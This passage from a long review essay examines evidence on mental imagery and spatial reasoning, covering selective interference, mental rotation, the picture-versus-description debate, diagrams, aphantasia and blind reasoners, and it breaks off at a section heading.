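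Warren looked for interference in ordinary recall. In his first experiment, 32 students studied lists of 16 line drawings or 16 words and recalled them aloud. During some tests, they also had to keep a stylus on a rotating target. A second experiment with 64 students allowed more time for recall, and a third with 28 students compared concrete and abstract words.

| Experiment | Items studied | Average recalled without tracking | Average recalled while tracking |
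|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pictures | 8.43 | 6.71 |
| 1 | Names of objects | 7.40 | 7.68 |
| 2 | Pictures | 9.53 | 8.67 |
| 2 | Names of objects | 8.65 | 8.12 |
| 3 | Concrete words | 11.10 | 10.81 |
| 3 | Abstract words | 8.03 | 8.30 |

Tracking the target significantly reduced recall of pictures in the first two experiments, but never significantly reduced recall of words. The contrast is less clear in the second experiment, where recall of words also fell a little and Warren could not show that the two declines differed. The third experiment is the hardest for Paivio's theory to explain. Participants recalled nearly three more concrete words than abstract ones, and had 5 seconds to imagine each word, yet tracking made almost no difference to their recall of concrete words.

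When Baddeley and colleagues had participants track a target while studying, this did not reduce the advantage of concrete material either. That result counts against the possible reply that images help people store concrete words but are no longer needed at recall. Baddeley and colleagues suggested that concreteness may be part of a word's meaning, which a visual task cannot disrupt. Another possibility, which Warren considered, is that words and pictures evoke different kinds of images. Neither explanation is secure, since both rest on a failure to find an effect. Selective interference is therefore good evidence that memory for pictures and layouts uses a system that also serves vision, but weak evidence that the concreteness effect depends on that system. It leaves open whether the shared system is visual or more broadly spatial.

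### Two kinds of knowledge in the brain

Most patients with brain damage who have trouble with the meanings of words have more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. Hoffman (2015), in *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, points out that this pattern can be explained without two codes. Plaut and Shallice reproduced it in a neural network with a single system for meaning. Concrete words activated more units in that system than abstract words did, which made them more resistant to damage.

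The opposite pattern is harder to explain this way. A patient known as AB gave good definitions of 90% of abstract words but only 50% of concrete ones. AB explained "supplication" as a serious request for help, but had no idea what a poster was. Another patient, SC, spoke fluently about his anxiety but could not name the tools he used to clear snow. He was much better at saying what objects were for than at judging their appearance. Hoffman takes such cases as evidence that the brain stores concrete and abstract knowledge in partly separate ways, and that knowledge of concrete words depends more on the senses.

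These patients are unusual, even among people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. After several cases were reported in people with the disease, some researchers took the loss of concrete words to be typical of it. But when Hoffman's group gave 19 people with the disease the same test, all did better with concrete words, by 9% to 44%. Hoffman also attributes some of the difficulty of abstract words to their changing meanings, which take more effort to work out, so even if there are two codes, they are not the only difference between concrete and abstract words.

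Brain scans of healthy people provide less clear evidence. Dual-coding theory predicts that abstract words will rely mainly on the left hemisphere, which is more specialised for language, and that concrete words will engage both hemispheres. Westbury and colleagues find this pattern in most of the studies they review, but the regions vary greatly between studies, and many studies used words that differed in more than concreteness.

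People who have been blind from birth offer a cleaner comparison, because they know many facts about colour that they can only have learned through language. The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and her colleagues scanned blind and sighted people as they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. In both groups, activity in part of the left anterior temporal lobe reflected which items have similar colours. Activity in visual areas reflected this only in sighted people. Bi discussed the results in *Dual Coding of Knowledge in the Human Brain* (2021) and concluded that the brain has one form of knowledge derived from the senses and another derived from language. The same fact can evidently exist in either form. The verbal form is enough for a person to know that two fruits are alike in colour, but it may not be enough for every use of that knowledge.

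### From recall to spatial reasoning

Imagery has a practical use in the method of loci, an ancient technique for memorising lists. A person imagines each item at a different point along a familiar route, then recalls the items by mentally walking the route again. In *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, Ondřej (2025) combined the results of experiments on adults and found that the method improved immediate recall of items in order by 0.88 standard deviations compared with repeating them. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person using the method would outperform about 81% of those who repeated the list.

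The 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 1.25, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than estimated, and Ondřej rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of imagery, because people who use the method think harder about each item than people who repeat a list, and they have a route to keep the items in order. Ondřej finds that the proposed mechanisms all fit the more general principle that people remember information better when they process it more deeply.

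The memory experiments therefore support Wu and colleagues' claim that imagery is useful, at least for remembering lists and pairs. They do not show that people need imagery to reason about space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* treats these as separate beliefs about what imagery does, and the second requires its own evidence. Participants did not have to work out how an object would look after it moved. In most of these experiments, the correct answer was a word they had already seen or heard, or the name of a picture.

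Brooks's task with the letter F comes closest to spatial reasoning, because participants had to move mentally around a remembered shape. Even there, the interference shows which mental resources people used, but not whether they could have done the task with others. In Byrne's experiment, the students who had only heard the farm list showed no sign of relying on a visual image. They still classified all ten items from memory, and took only a few seconds longer than those who had seen the farm and could answer aloud.

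## Mental rotation and the dispute over the format of images

In the 1970s, psychologists began timing people on spatial tasks, such as comparing objects seen from different angles. The results started a long argument about whether mental images are more like pictures or descriptions.

### Rotating objects

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings depicted the same object, in orientations up to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants could not reject a pair by spotting a feature that only one object had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes,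 and were wrong 3.2% of the time.

For matching pairs, response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the objects. It was about 1 second when the orientations were the same and between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate of rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second, a slope of about 17 milliseconds per degree. For an angle of $\theta$ degrees, the time in seconds is therefore approximately

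$$t = 1 + \frac{\theta}{60}.$$

A pair 80 degrees apart should take $1 + 80/60 \approx 2.3$ seconds, and a pair 160 degrees apart about 3.7 seconds. A person who needed 6 seconds at 180 degrees rotated the image at about 36 degrees per second, slower than the average of 60.

In some pairs, one drawing was a copy of the other turned on the page. In others, the object had turned in depth, which changes the drawing in more complicated ways. Participants took no longer to compare objects turned in depth, so they seem to have compared three-dimensional objects rather than flat drawings. All of them said they imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed. Knowing the axis and direction of the turn in advance reduced their times by no more than 20%. Shepard and Metzler tentatively inferred from this that participants spent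 most of the time on the rotation itself.

### Scanning a remembered map

In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) looked for a similar relationship between time and distance. Eleven students learned a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks, practising until they could draw each one within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark and heard the name of another object. If that object was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The landmarks formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart, and the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

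Another group focused on the first landmark in the same way, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. These students answered faster, and the correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser concluded that distance matters only when people actually scan an image.

They also considered whether people might be working through a list of landmarks, with distant ones further apart on the list. To test this, they had students scan an imagined row of letters. Scanning times rose with distance even when the number of letters in between stayed the same, which a simple list would not explain.

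A final experiment gave less tidy results. Students pictured a simple face, focused on the mouth, then glanced up to check whether the eyes were light or dark. When they pictured the face at half size and the eyes matched the description they heard, each extra 2.54 cm between mouth and eyes in the original drawing added 109 milliseconds to their response time. At full size the imagined distances should be twice as long, so each extra 2.54 cm should add about 218 milliseconds. The full-size times did not fit this prediction. They fitted better if students had compromised between halving the face's length and halving its area, but the experimenters made this assumption after seeing the results.

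### Kosslyn's picture-like display

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn explained such findings by comparing a mental image to the display a computer program draws on a screen from stored data. According to Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979), long-term memory holds information about the island in a more abstract form. A person imagines the island by using that information to build a temporary display in a spatial medium, which Kosslyn later called the visual buffer. Other processes, the "mind's eye", inspect the display and identify what is there. To scan from the hut to the well, attention has to cross the part of the display between them, so scanning a longer distance takes more time. Rotation takes longer for larger angles if the display turns in small steps, as it did in one of Kosslyn's computer simulations.

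The display has to depict, meaning that each part of it represents a part of the object, but it need not resemble a photograph. For example, the rear of an imagined car represents the rear of the car. Language does not work this way, because "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but does not represent part of the car. A display that depicts a shape must also give it some size and orientation, whereas a description can leave both out.

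Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues support this account with an experiment on the parts of animals. People associate cats more strongly with claws than with heads, and participants were faster to confirm that cats have claws than that they have heads. But when they had to find the part in a mental image, they were faster for the head, which is larger. If they had been consulting a list of facts about cats in both tasks, they should have been faster for claws both times.

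### Pylyshyn's tacit knowledge

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thinks that the scanning results come from what people know about the world. In *Mental Imagery: In Search of a Theory* (2002), he argues that asking people to imagine something is asking them to simulate what it would be like to see it. People have tacit knowledge, which they can't necessarily state, that a real speck takes longer to travel further, so they wait longer before pressing the button for a distant landmark. They could do this even if they had stored the map as descriptions, such as "the well is 6 cm from the hut", although a description of a longer distance need not itself be longer.

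Pylyshyn gives the example of imagining a yellow filter on top of a blue one. People who know how filters combine will imagine green, and people who don't will generally imagine the wrong colour. The colour they imagine depends on their knowledge, since anyone can make the imagined overlap whatever colour they like.

Pylyshyn proposes separating the effects of knowledge from those of fixed mechanisms by changing what people believe about a task. If the results change accordingly, they do not come from a fixed property of the imagery system. He and Liam Bannon had participants imagine a map with lights on it, where one light went off as another came on. The time people took to "see" the new light did not depend on how far away it was. In another experiment, participants focused on one place on an imagined map and then judged its compass direction from a second place. Distance again had no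 effect, although they needed the layout of the map to answer.

These experiments show that people do not have to scan an image continuously. People might store the map as a description, but they might also store it as a picture-like display across which attention can jump, as the eyes jump across a page. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people's speeds in scanning images correlated highly with their speeds in scanning visible displays. A general belief that longer distances take more time would not predict such a close match, although people might be able to imitate their own speed of looking.

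Mental rotation is harder to explain through tacit knowledge than map scanning is. Shepard and Metzler asked participants for quick, correct answers and did not tell them to imagine a rotation. Anyone who could compare two descriptions directly would have had good reason to do that instead of imagining a slow rotation. Pylyshyn could reply that simulating a rotation was the only method participants knew for such unfamiliar shapes, but they would still have been reasoning by simulation, whatever its format.

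Pylyshyn defends what he calls the null hypothesis, that thinking in images uses the same format and processes as other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that in his "heart of hearts" he does not believe this, but he complains that nobody has satisfactorily explained how images differ.

### How one format can imitate another

John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behavioural experiments could not settle the dispute, because nobody can test a representation on its own. A person's behaviour depends on both the representation and the processes that operate on it, so a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

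Suppose that, according to a picture theory, people encode what they see as an internal picture $I$, transform it with a process $T$, and produce a response with a process $D$. Let $f$ translate each possible picture into a description, never giving two different pictures the same description, and let $f^{-1}$ translate back. A rival theory can then use descriptions with the processes

$$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}.$$

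$T^*$ turns the description into a picture, transforms the picture, and turns the result back into a description. If it starts with $f(I)$, it ends with $f(T(I))$, which describes the picture that the first theory would have produced. The two theories therefore predict the same response, and also the same response time if each step takes equally long in both.

The formula specifies only what the new process must achieve, and there may be a simpler way to achieve it than translating back and forth. Anderson illustrates this with a tilted letter R. In the picture version, the mind stores R as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the whole pattern by a small angle at each step, and compares the result with an upright R. In the description version, it stores the letter's orientation and a list of its lines, their lengths and the angles between them. Each step changes only the angles that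 specify the orientation. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes a sixth of a second, which is Shepard and Metzler's rate, both versions correct an 80-degree tilt in eight steps, or about 1.3 seconds.

The straight line in Shepard and Metzler's data is evidence that people rotate gradually, but not for a particular format. Anderson argues that small steps are no more arbitrary for descriptions than for pictures. A description could go from 80 degrees to 0 in a single step, but a program could also calculate the final position of every square in the grid at once.

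Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues accept that other theories can explain the rotation results. They object that these theories are contrived and have not led to new predictions, whereas imagery theories predicted the results. Anderson had already answered that successful predictions support a representation and its processes as a pair. He is correct, but the predictions still give researchers a reason to prefer the pair that made them.

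Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing Theories of Representation*, denies that Anderson's theorem supports his conclusions. He disputes, among other things, the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of the two theories, and the theorem does depend on that assumption. "The well is east of the hut" does not say how far east, so a theory that stores only such statements cannot reproduce scanning times that depend on distance. The theorem therefore applies only to descriptions that are as detailed as the picture.

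Timing can impose another limit. If the only available version of $T^*$ had to translate back and forth, it would have to do so very quickly to match the response times predicted by the picture theory. Anderson acknowledged that knowledge of the brain's machinery might rule out such speed, but he thought psychologists did not yet have that knowledge. Response times can therefore help identify a format if there is independent evidence about how long each operation takes.

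Anderson also considered which design would be most efficient. Programmers had added arrays and strings to the computer language LISP because some operations were very slow with lists, even though lists could represent the same information. By analogy, he found it plausible that the mind uses three codes, although a single code would be simpler.

### Evidence from the brain

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. In 1978 the main evidence of this kind was that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. He pointed out that the right hemisphere could simply store descriptions of visual things, or contain the processes that work on them.

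Brain imaging offered a more direct test. The early visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, is laid out roughly like a map, with neighbouring points responding to neighbouring parts of the visual field. In *Mental Images and the Brain*, Kosslyn argues that this area supports depictive representations when people see. If people also use it to imagine things, imagery cannot rely entirely on the kinds of representations that underlie language.

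Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The Heterogeneity of Mental Representation*, judged that the evidence had settled the debate in favour of more than one format. A review by Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) describes imagery as a weak form of perception and reports that the brain represents imagined and seen things in similar ways. This similarity could be a by-product of imagining, so experiments that interfere with brain activity are especially important. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, Kosslyn and colleagues found through brain stimulation that the early visual cortex plays a causal role in imagery.

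The same review gives reasons for doubt. Bartolomeo and colleagues attribute the crucial role to the left fusiform gyrus, a different visual area, and some researchers have found imagery-related patterns in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia. Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, reports that researchers still intensely debate its role in imagery more than three decades after the first scans. She wants them to ask how the area is involved instead of whether it is.

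Pylyshyn accepts that imagery and vision may share mechanisms, but makes the more basic objection that this reveals little about the format of images. A map-like pattern of activity supports Kosslyn's theory only if the brain uses its spatial layout, for example by moving attention across it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the debate is substantive, citing a study in which researchers with vivid imagery were more likely to favour the picture-like view.

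The scans make it less plausible that people imagine entirely in abstract descriptions. *Reinterpretation in Visual Imagery Is Possible without Visual Cues* describes a general consensus against that view, based on behavioural and brain evidence. However, finding that an imagined shape produces a pattern in the visual cortex does not show that people use this pattern to rotate Shepard and Metzler's figures.

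### Same information, different cost

Even if two formats can support the same answers, one may make an answer much easier to reach. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The representations are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

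Simon gives an example in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*. A rectangle ABCD is twice as wide as it is high. E is the midpoint of the top side, AB, and F is the midpoint of the bottom side, CD. Do the lines EF and AC cross inside the rectangle?

This description contains enough information to prove that EF and AC cross, but the proof takes some geometry. With D at (0, 0), C at (2, 0), B at (2, 1) and A at (0, 1), EF is the line $x = 1$ and AC is the line $y = 1 - x/2$, so they meet at (1, 0.5). In a drawing, a person sees the crossing directly. The description, the coordinates and the drawing are informationally equivalent, but for people they are not computationally equivalent.

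Larkin and Simon trace much of the difference to search. Someone using a list of sentences may have to look through the whole list to find two facts that belong together, whereas a diagram often puts them in the same place. Diagrams also make explicit some facts that the sentences leave out. For example, drawing a line across two parallel lines shows the eight angles this creates, which a sentence describing the lines does not mention.

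The benefit of a diagram depends on what the user can do with it. A chess expert can see an open file, an empty column of squares, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to make inferences from them. Likewise, a machine that can produce a picture may gain little from it unless it can find the information it needs there.

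This distinction affects how to interpret the theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits how much a picture can reduce uncertainty. Their limit concerns information, not the work needed to extract it, so a picture could still help a model with limited computation even when a verbal description omits nothing. Larkin and Simon analyze only representations on paper, so it remains open whether the same holds inside a mind or a neural network.

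A mental picture is not always the easier method, even for people. Simon extended his puzzle by adding a line from B to F, which crosses AC at a point H, and marking the midpoint of BF as J. He then asked people to work out in their heads how much longer HF is than JH. Fewer than half could answer. With coordinates, H is at (4/3, 1/3) and J is at (3/2, 1/2), and a few lines of arithmetic show that HF is twice as long as JH.

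## Spatial reasoning in people without visual imagery

If people need visual images to reason about space, those who cannot form them should do it badly. Between 1% and 4% of people have aphantasia, depending on the definition. Most studies identify it with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture scenes such as a rising sun and rate 16 aspects of them from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Totals run from 16 to 80, and researchers have set the upper limit for aphantasia anywhere from 23 to 32. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, points out that someone could score 32 with moderately clear images for some items and none for others. Many of the aphantasia groups in these studies therefore include people with a little imagery.

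### Searching for hidden objects

Wu and colleagues base their claim that imagery is useful partly on a visual search experiment. *Where's Wanda?* (Monzel and Reuter, 2023) compared 104 people with aphantasia with 104 controls of the same age and gender. For each of six crowded pictures like those in children's books, participants looked at an object for as long as they liked, then searched for it in the picture and clicked on it when they found it. Nobody told them to imagine the object first.

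People with aphantasia searched for an average of 8.95 seconds, about 20% longer than controls, who averaged 7.46 seconds. The standardised difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.31). If search times were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with aphantasia would be slower than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time. Imagery scores alone explained 1.8% of the variation in search times. The groups still differed after Monzel and Reuter adjusted for age and general processing speed, and both groups had spent about equally long looking at the objects beforehand.

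The experiment measured only how long participants took to click on the right object. Monzel and Reuter give no error rates, so their results cannot show whether people with aphantasia search less accurately.

Monzel and Reuter suggest that a mental image of the object could guide attention towards it or help people decide whether they are looking at the right thing. In both cases, the image would help people recognise something by its appearance. Participants did not have to work out how an object would look from behind or where it would end up after moving, so the experiment provides little evidence about spatial reasoning.

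Other search experiments have had mixed results. In *Imagine, and you will find* (2021), Monzel, Keidel and Reuter asked participants to imagine an object before looking for its picture. People with aphantasia were again slower than people with visual imagery, but not in a verbal version of the task. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes another task, in which participants imagined a colour and then reported where a coloured square had an opening. The colour cue seemed to affect both groups similarly, which the reviewers attribute to instructions so complicated that they prevented visual priming.

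### Rotating shapes without picturing them

Mental rotation is a more direct test. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave two tasks to people with aphantasia and to controls. One used pairs of block shapes like Shepard and Metzler's. In the other, participants judged which hand of a human figure held a particular shape. People with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than controls on both tasks.

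The participants with aphantasia might have been more careful, since people who take their time usually make fewer mistakes. On the block task, slower controls were more accurate. But within the aphantasia group, the faster people were more accurate, which makes caution a less convincing explanation.

Controls generally reported imagining the object turning, while people with aphantasia reported favouring analytic strategies based on logical rules. But both groups took longer and made more errors as the angle increased. A steady rise in response time therefore does not by itself show that someone is rotating a visual image. Comparing the parts of two shapes by rule may also get harder as the angle grows, or people with aphantasia may rotate something they do not experience as a picture.

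A man known as M.X., who suddenly lost his visual imagery, seems to have used both kinds of method. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his performance on a rotation task with that of ten controls. His response times rose between 0 and 40 degrees, then stayed roughly flat up to 160 degrees, and he was as accurate as the controls. He said he compared angles by looking at them. This took longer overall, but the amount of rotation made little difference.

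M.X. behaved differently when he judged rotated letters. *Spatial transformation in mental rotation tasks in aphantasia*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports that his brain produced an electrical signal associated with mental rotation during this task. The signal varied with the angle, as it did in controls, but only for normal letters, not mirror-reversed ones. M.X. could evidently still carry out spatial transformations after losing visual imagery, although he may not have used them in every task.

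*Individuals with congenital aphantasia show no significant neuropsychological deficits* (Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of abilities. According to Phillips, people with aphantasia were as accurate as controls at rotating shapes, reproducing a sequence of locations and working out how many moves it would take to rearrange coloured balls. They were somewhat slower at the harder ball problems, and those with the lowest possible imagery score were also slower at rotation.

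Imagining a rotation may still be the better method for people who can do it. *Mental Rotation is a weak measure of the propensity to visualise* reports that participants who mentally rotated the objects did better overall than those who used other strategies. But the vividness of their imagery was only weakly related to how much a change of viewpoint affected their performance. Phillips reports that Dean and Morris similarly found in 2003 that general vividness scores did not predict performance on rotation tasks, but people's answers about how easily they could imagine the particular shape turning did.

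### Remembering scenes and orientations

In *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing*, Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues (2020) studied memory in 61 people with aphantasia and 52 controls. Participants looked at photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room for 10 seconds each, without knowing what task would follow. They then drew the rooms from memory with a computer mouse, and later copied the photographs while looking at them. Online workers scored the drawings.

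| Measure | People with aphantasia | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per drawing from memory | 4.98 | 6.32 |
| Objects per copied drawing | 20.07 | 18.00 |
| Memory drawings that contained colour | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Memory drawings that contained writing | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Memory drawings with an object not in the photograph | 3 of 176 | 14 of 152 |
| Average horizontal error in placing objects | 64 pixels | 61 pixels |
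| Average vertical error in placing objects | 65 pixels | 69 pixels |

People with aphantasia drew an average of 1.34 fewer objects from memory than controls did, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many objects they copied, or in how accurately they placed and sized the objects they remembered. One participant explained, "I had to remember a list of objects rather than the picture." A list of names would not record where the objects were, so people with aphantasia presumably remembered the layout in some other way.

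Phillips is less sure that the participants without imagery had worse memory for objects. They drew fewer objects that were not in the photographs, so they may have drawn only what they felt certain about. They also spent less time on each memory drawing, 71 seconds compared with 119. The result for spatial memory needs similar caution, because the scorers could measure the positions of only the objects that participants chose to draw.

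Experiments on working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, avoid some of these problems. Phillips reviews several in which participants had to remember the tilt of a striped patch. In 2021 Keogh and colleagues found that people with aphantasia did as well as controls. Most people remember vertical and horizontal stripes better than slanted ones, but the participants with aphantasia did not. They may have relied on labels such as "two o'clock".

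Knight and colleagues tried to rule out such labels in 2022 by showing the patch for only a quarter of a second and then covering it with another pattern. Participants reported its tilt 9 seconds later. Even people with the lowest possible imagery score did not differ significantly from controls. They could have remembered the tilt without a picture or a word. In a similar task by Reeder and colleagues, people with aphantasia said they remembered where on the screen a bar ended or imagined tracing it with a finger.

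The methods that people with aphantasia use in place of visual imagery may work less well when a task requires great precision. In 2018, Jacobs and colleagues found that one person with aphantasia had worse working memory than controls only at the hardest level. A single case cannot establish a general limit, but most of the other tasks may have been too easy to reveal one.

### How things look and where they are

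Phillips explains this pattern by distinguishing two kinds of imagery. Object imagery represents how things look, including their colour, brightness and texture. Spatial imagery represents where things are, how they are arranged and how they move. It can be quite abstract and may draw on touch or movement as well as sight. Phillips proposes that most people diagnosed with aphantasia lack object imagery but still have spatial imagery. They do not report their spatial imagery on the usual questionnaire, which asks only about visual images and how they compare with normal vision.

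Questionnaires that ask about object and spatial imagery separately support this view. In Bainbridge and colleagues' study, participants with aphantasia rated their object imagery much lower than controls did, but their spatial imagery about the same. Some people may have the reverse condition, lacking spatial imagery but not object imagery. In a survey of 434 people that Phillips cites, 3.1% seemed to lack object imagery, 3.5% spatial imagery, and only one person both.

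Brain damage can also impair object imagery and spare spatial imagery, or the reverse. In 1985 Levine and colleagues described two patients, one with excellent spatial imagery but poor object imagery and one with the opposite problem. A general loss of ability cannot explain both cases. In 1988 Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient, L.H., who performed normally at rotating shapes, scanning a remembered map and remembering positions in a grid, but did very badly at remembering colours, comparing the sizes of things and saying what animals' tails were like.

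Interference experiments distinguish spatial from visual processing in healthy people. In Brooks's and Byrne's experiments, pointing interfered with memory for shapes and layouts, but people had to look where they pointed. In 1980, Baddeley and Lieberman removed the visual part by blindfolding participants and found that tracking the location of a sound still interfered with spatial imagery. The two tasks must therefore have competed for a system that handles space without needing vision. The complementary claim, that purely visual tasks interfere with object imagery, is less secure because it rests partly on Atwood's experiment, which others failed to replicate.

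Liu and Bartolomeo's 2023 experiment fits the same division. Participants imagined two things and compared them, for example deciding whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were about as accurate as controls in every category. They were slower to compare shapes, colours, faces and other visual features, but not spatial relations.

### People born blind

People who have been blind from birth provide a stronger test, because they have no visual experiences to remember. *Visual Imagery in Deductive Reasoning*, by Knauff and May, reviews several experiments on the spatial abilities of congenitally blind people. In 1976 Marmor and Zaback adapted the mental rotation task for blind people and found that they, too, took longer when the angle of rotation was larger. In 1983 Kerr found that imagined distance and size affected the response times of blind and sighted people in almost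 the same way.

*Imagery and spatial processes in blindness and visual impairment* finds that blind people sometimes do worse than sighted people on tasks thought to require imagery, but that "surprisingly often this is not the case". Blind people often seem to use different mental processes. Sight may therefore help people develop spatial skills, but touch, hearing and movement can provide enough information to represent and rotate a shape.

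Paivio's imagery code includes the feel of objects, so someone who imagines turning a block in their hands is using imagery in his sense. Blind people therefore need not be reasoning in words. The findings count against the idea that spatial reasoning needs visual images, but they are compatible with the broader claim that it needs a nonverbal code.

### When images slow reasoning down

Visual images can even make reasoning harder. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2002), in *Visual imagery can impede reasoning*, argued that earlier studies had confused how easily people can picture a relation with how easily they can represent it spatially. For example, people can picture a dirty cat and a less dirty dog, but the picture does not put the animals in any useful order.

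In one of the experiments they summarise in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis* (2003), 24 participants judged whether conclusions followed from short descriptions. One problem stated that a dog was cleaner than a cat and an ape dirtier than the cat, then asked whether the dog was cleaner than the ape. Others had the same structure but used different relations:

| Ease of imagining the relation | Example | Average time for correct answers |
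|---|---|---|
| Easy to arrange in space, hard to picture | Ancestor of, descendant of | 3.52 seconds |
| Easy to do both | Above, below | 3.74 seconds |
| Hard to do either | Better, worse | 3.81 seconds |
| Easy to picture, hard to arrange in space | Cleaner, dirtier | 4.48 seconds |

Participants took about two-thirds of a second longer over visual relations than over relations that were hard to imagine visually or spatially, though they were no less accurate. This was the only statistically reliable slowdown. Knauff and Johnson-Laird think people solve such problems with a mental model, an abstract arrangement of the items in order. Someone who pictures a muddy cat has to ignore the mud to work out the order. In a separate experiment, 12 men heard similar problems in a brain scanner. All the problems activated areas associated with spatial processing, but only the visual relations also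 activated an early visual area.

If images cause the delay, people who do not form them should not be delayed. Knauff and May tested this with 24 sighted students, 30 blindfolded students and 10 people blind from birth. The sighted students correctly answered 86.9% of the visual problems and 94.8% of the problems that were hard to imagine either visually or spatially. The blindfolded students showed a similar difference. The blind participants did about equally well on both types, with 75.0% and 73.6% correct respectively.

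But ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The blind participants were also much slower, averaging more than 5 seconds compared with about 1 second for the sighted students. Knauff and May recruited the blind participants from self-help groups rather than a university, so differences in education or practice with tests might explain some of this gap.

*The impact of mental images on reasoning* describes an online version of the experiment for people with aphantasia. Controls again took longer to solve visual problems. The results for people with aphantasia were inconclusive, but their delay may have been smaller, especially among those with no imagery at all. There is therefore good evidence that irrelevant visual detail slows typical reasoners, but only tentative evidence that people without visual imagery avoid the effect. The experiments also do not show that images hinder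 reasoning when the details matter to the answer.

### Could the images be unconscious?

A defender of visual imagery could reply that people with aphantasia have visual images but are not aware of them. Paivio's theory allows for this. So does the definition favoured in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which counts any perceptual representation not directly triggered by the senses as mental imagery, whether or not the person experiences it.

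Brain scans provide some support. In 2024, Weber and colleagues could tell from activity in early visual areas which striped patch a person was remembering, equally well in people with aphantasia and controls. In 2025, Chang and colleagues reported that they could also tell from this activity what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. The patterns resembled those produced by seeing in controls, but not in people with aphantasia. According to Phillips, this suggests that the two groups' representations differ in content or format. They might not be specifically visual either, since sounds can also produce distinctive patterns in early visual areas.

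Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, looked for signs of unconscious imagery in how people understand words. They asked 30 people with aphantasia and 29 controls to decide whether one word named a physical part of another, as "horns" does for "bull". For some participants, the wrong pairs were unrelated, like "apple" and "cloud", so they could answer by noticing whether the words went together. For others, the wrong pairs were related, like "banana" and "chimpanzee", so this shortcut did not work. Speed and colleagues expected the second group to rely on mental simulation, a quick and automatic reactivation of what things look or feel like.

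People with aphantasia and controls responded similarly. Participants took an average of 819 milliseconds to respond to correct pairs when the wrong pairs were unrelated, and 956 milliseconds when they were related. In the harder condition, with related wrong pairs, response times in both groups could be partly predicted from other people's ratings of each part's perceptual features, such as whether the part appeared in their first image of the object. Beyond what word associations explained, these ratings explained 0.9% of the variation in response times for people with aphantasia and 0.7% for controls.

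The effects are small, and each combination of group and condition had only about 15 people. A person might also know that horns are a prominent part of a bull without representing what they look like. Speed and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, which Scholz has proposed for other tasks, but think it less likely because the perceptual ratings predicted response times. Even if they are right, recognising that a bull has horns does not require moving or rotating an image.

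Other evidence suggests that people with aphantasia do lack visual imagery. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils shrink slightly, but Kay and colleagues found in 2022 that this does not happen in people with aphantasia. Imagining a red or green pattern also makes most people, but not those with aphantasia, more likely to see that pattern first when each eye is shown a different one. Speed and colleagues cite an experiment by Purkart and colleagues that found no sign of this effect even when participants had learned to associate the patterns with colours and did not have to imagine anything deliberately.

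In 2025, Michel and colleagues defended unconscious imagery by suggesting that people with aphantasia might not have engaged their imagery in these tests. Phillips replies that their pupils widened when they had more items to imagine, which indicates that they were trying. Spatial imagery explains both sets of findings more simply, because it would help with rotation and layout but would not make anyone's pupils react to an imagined light.

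The unconscious-imagery reply also creates a problem for Wu and colleagues, who cite people with aphantasia to show what happens when imagery is absent. If these people have unconscious visual images, their slower searches show only the effect of lacking conscious ones. If they do not, their accuracy at mental rotation shows that people can reason about space without visual images. Neither possibility supports the claim that spatial reasoning requires visual imagery.

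### Which premise survives

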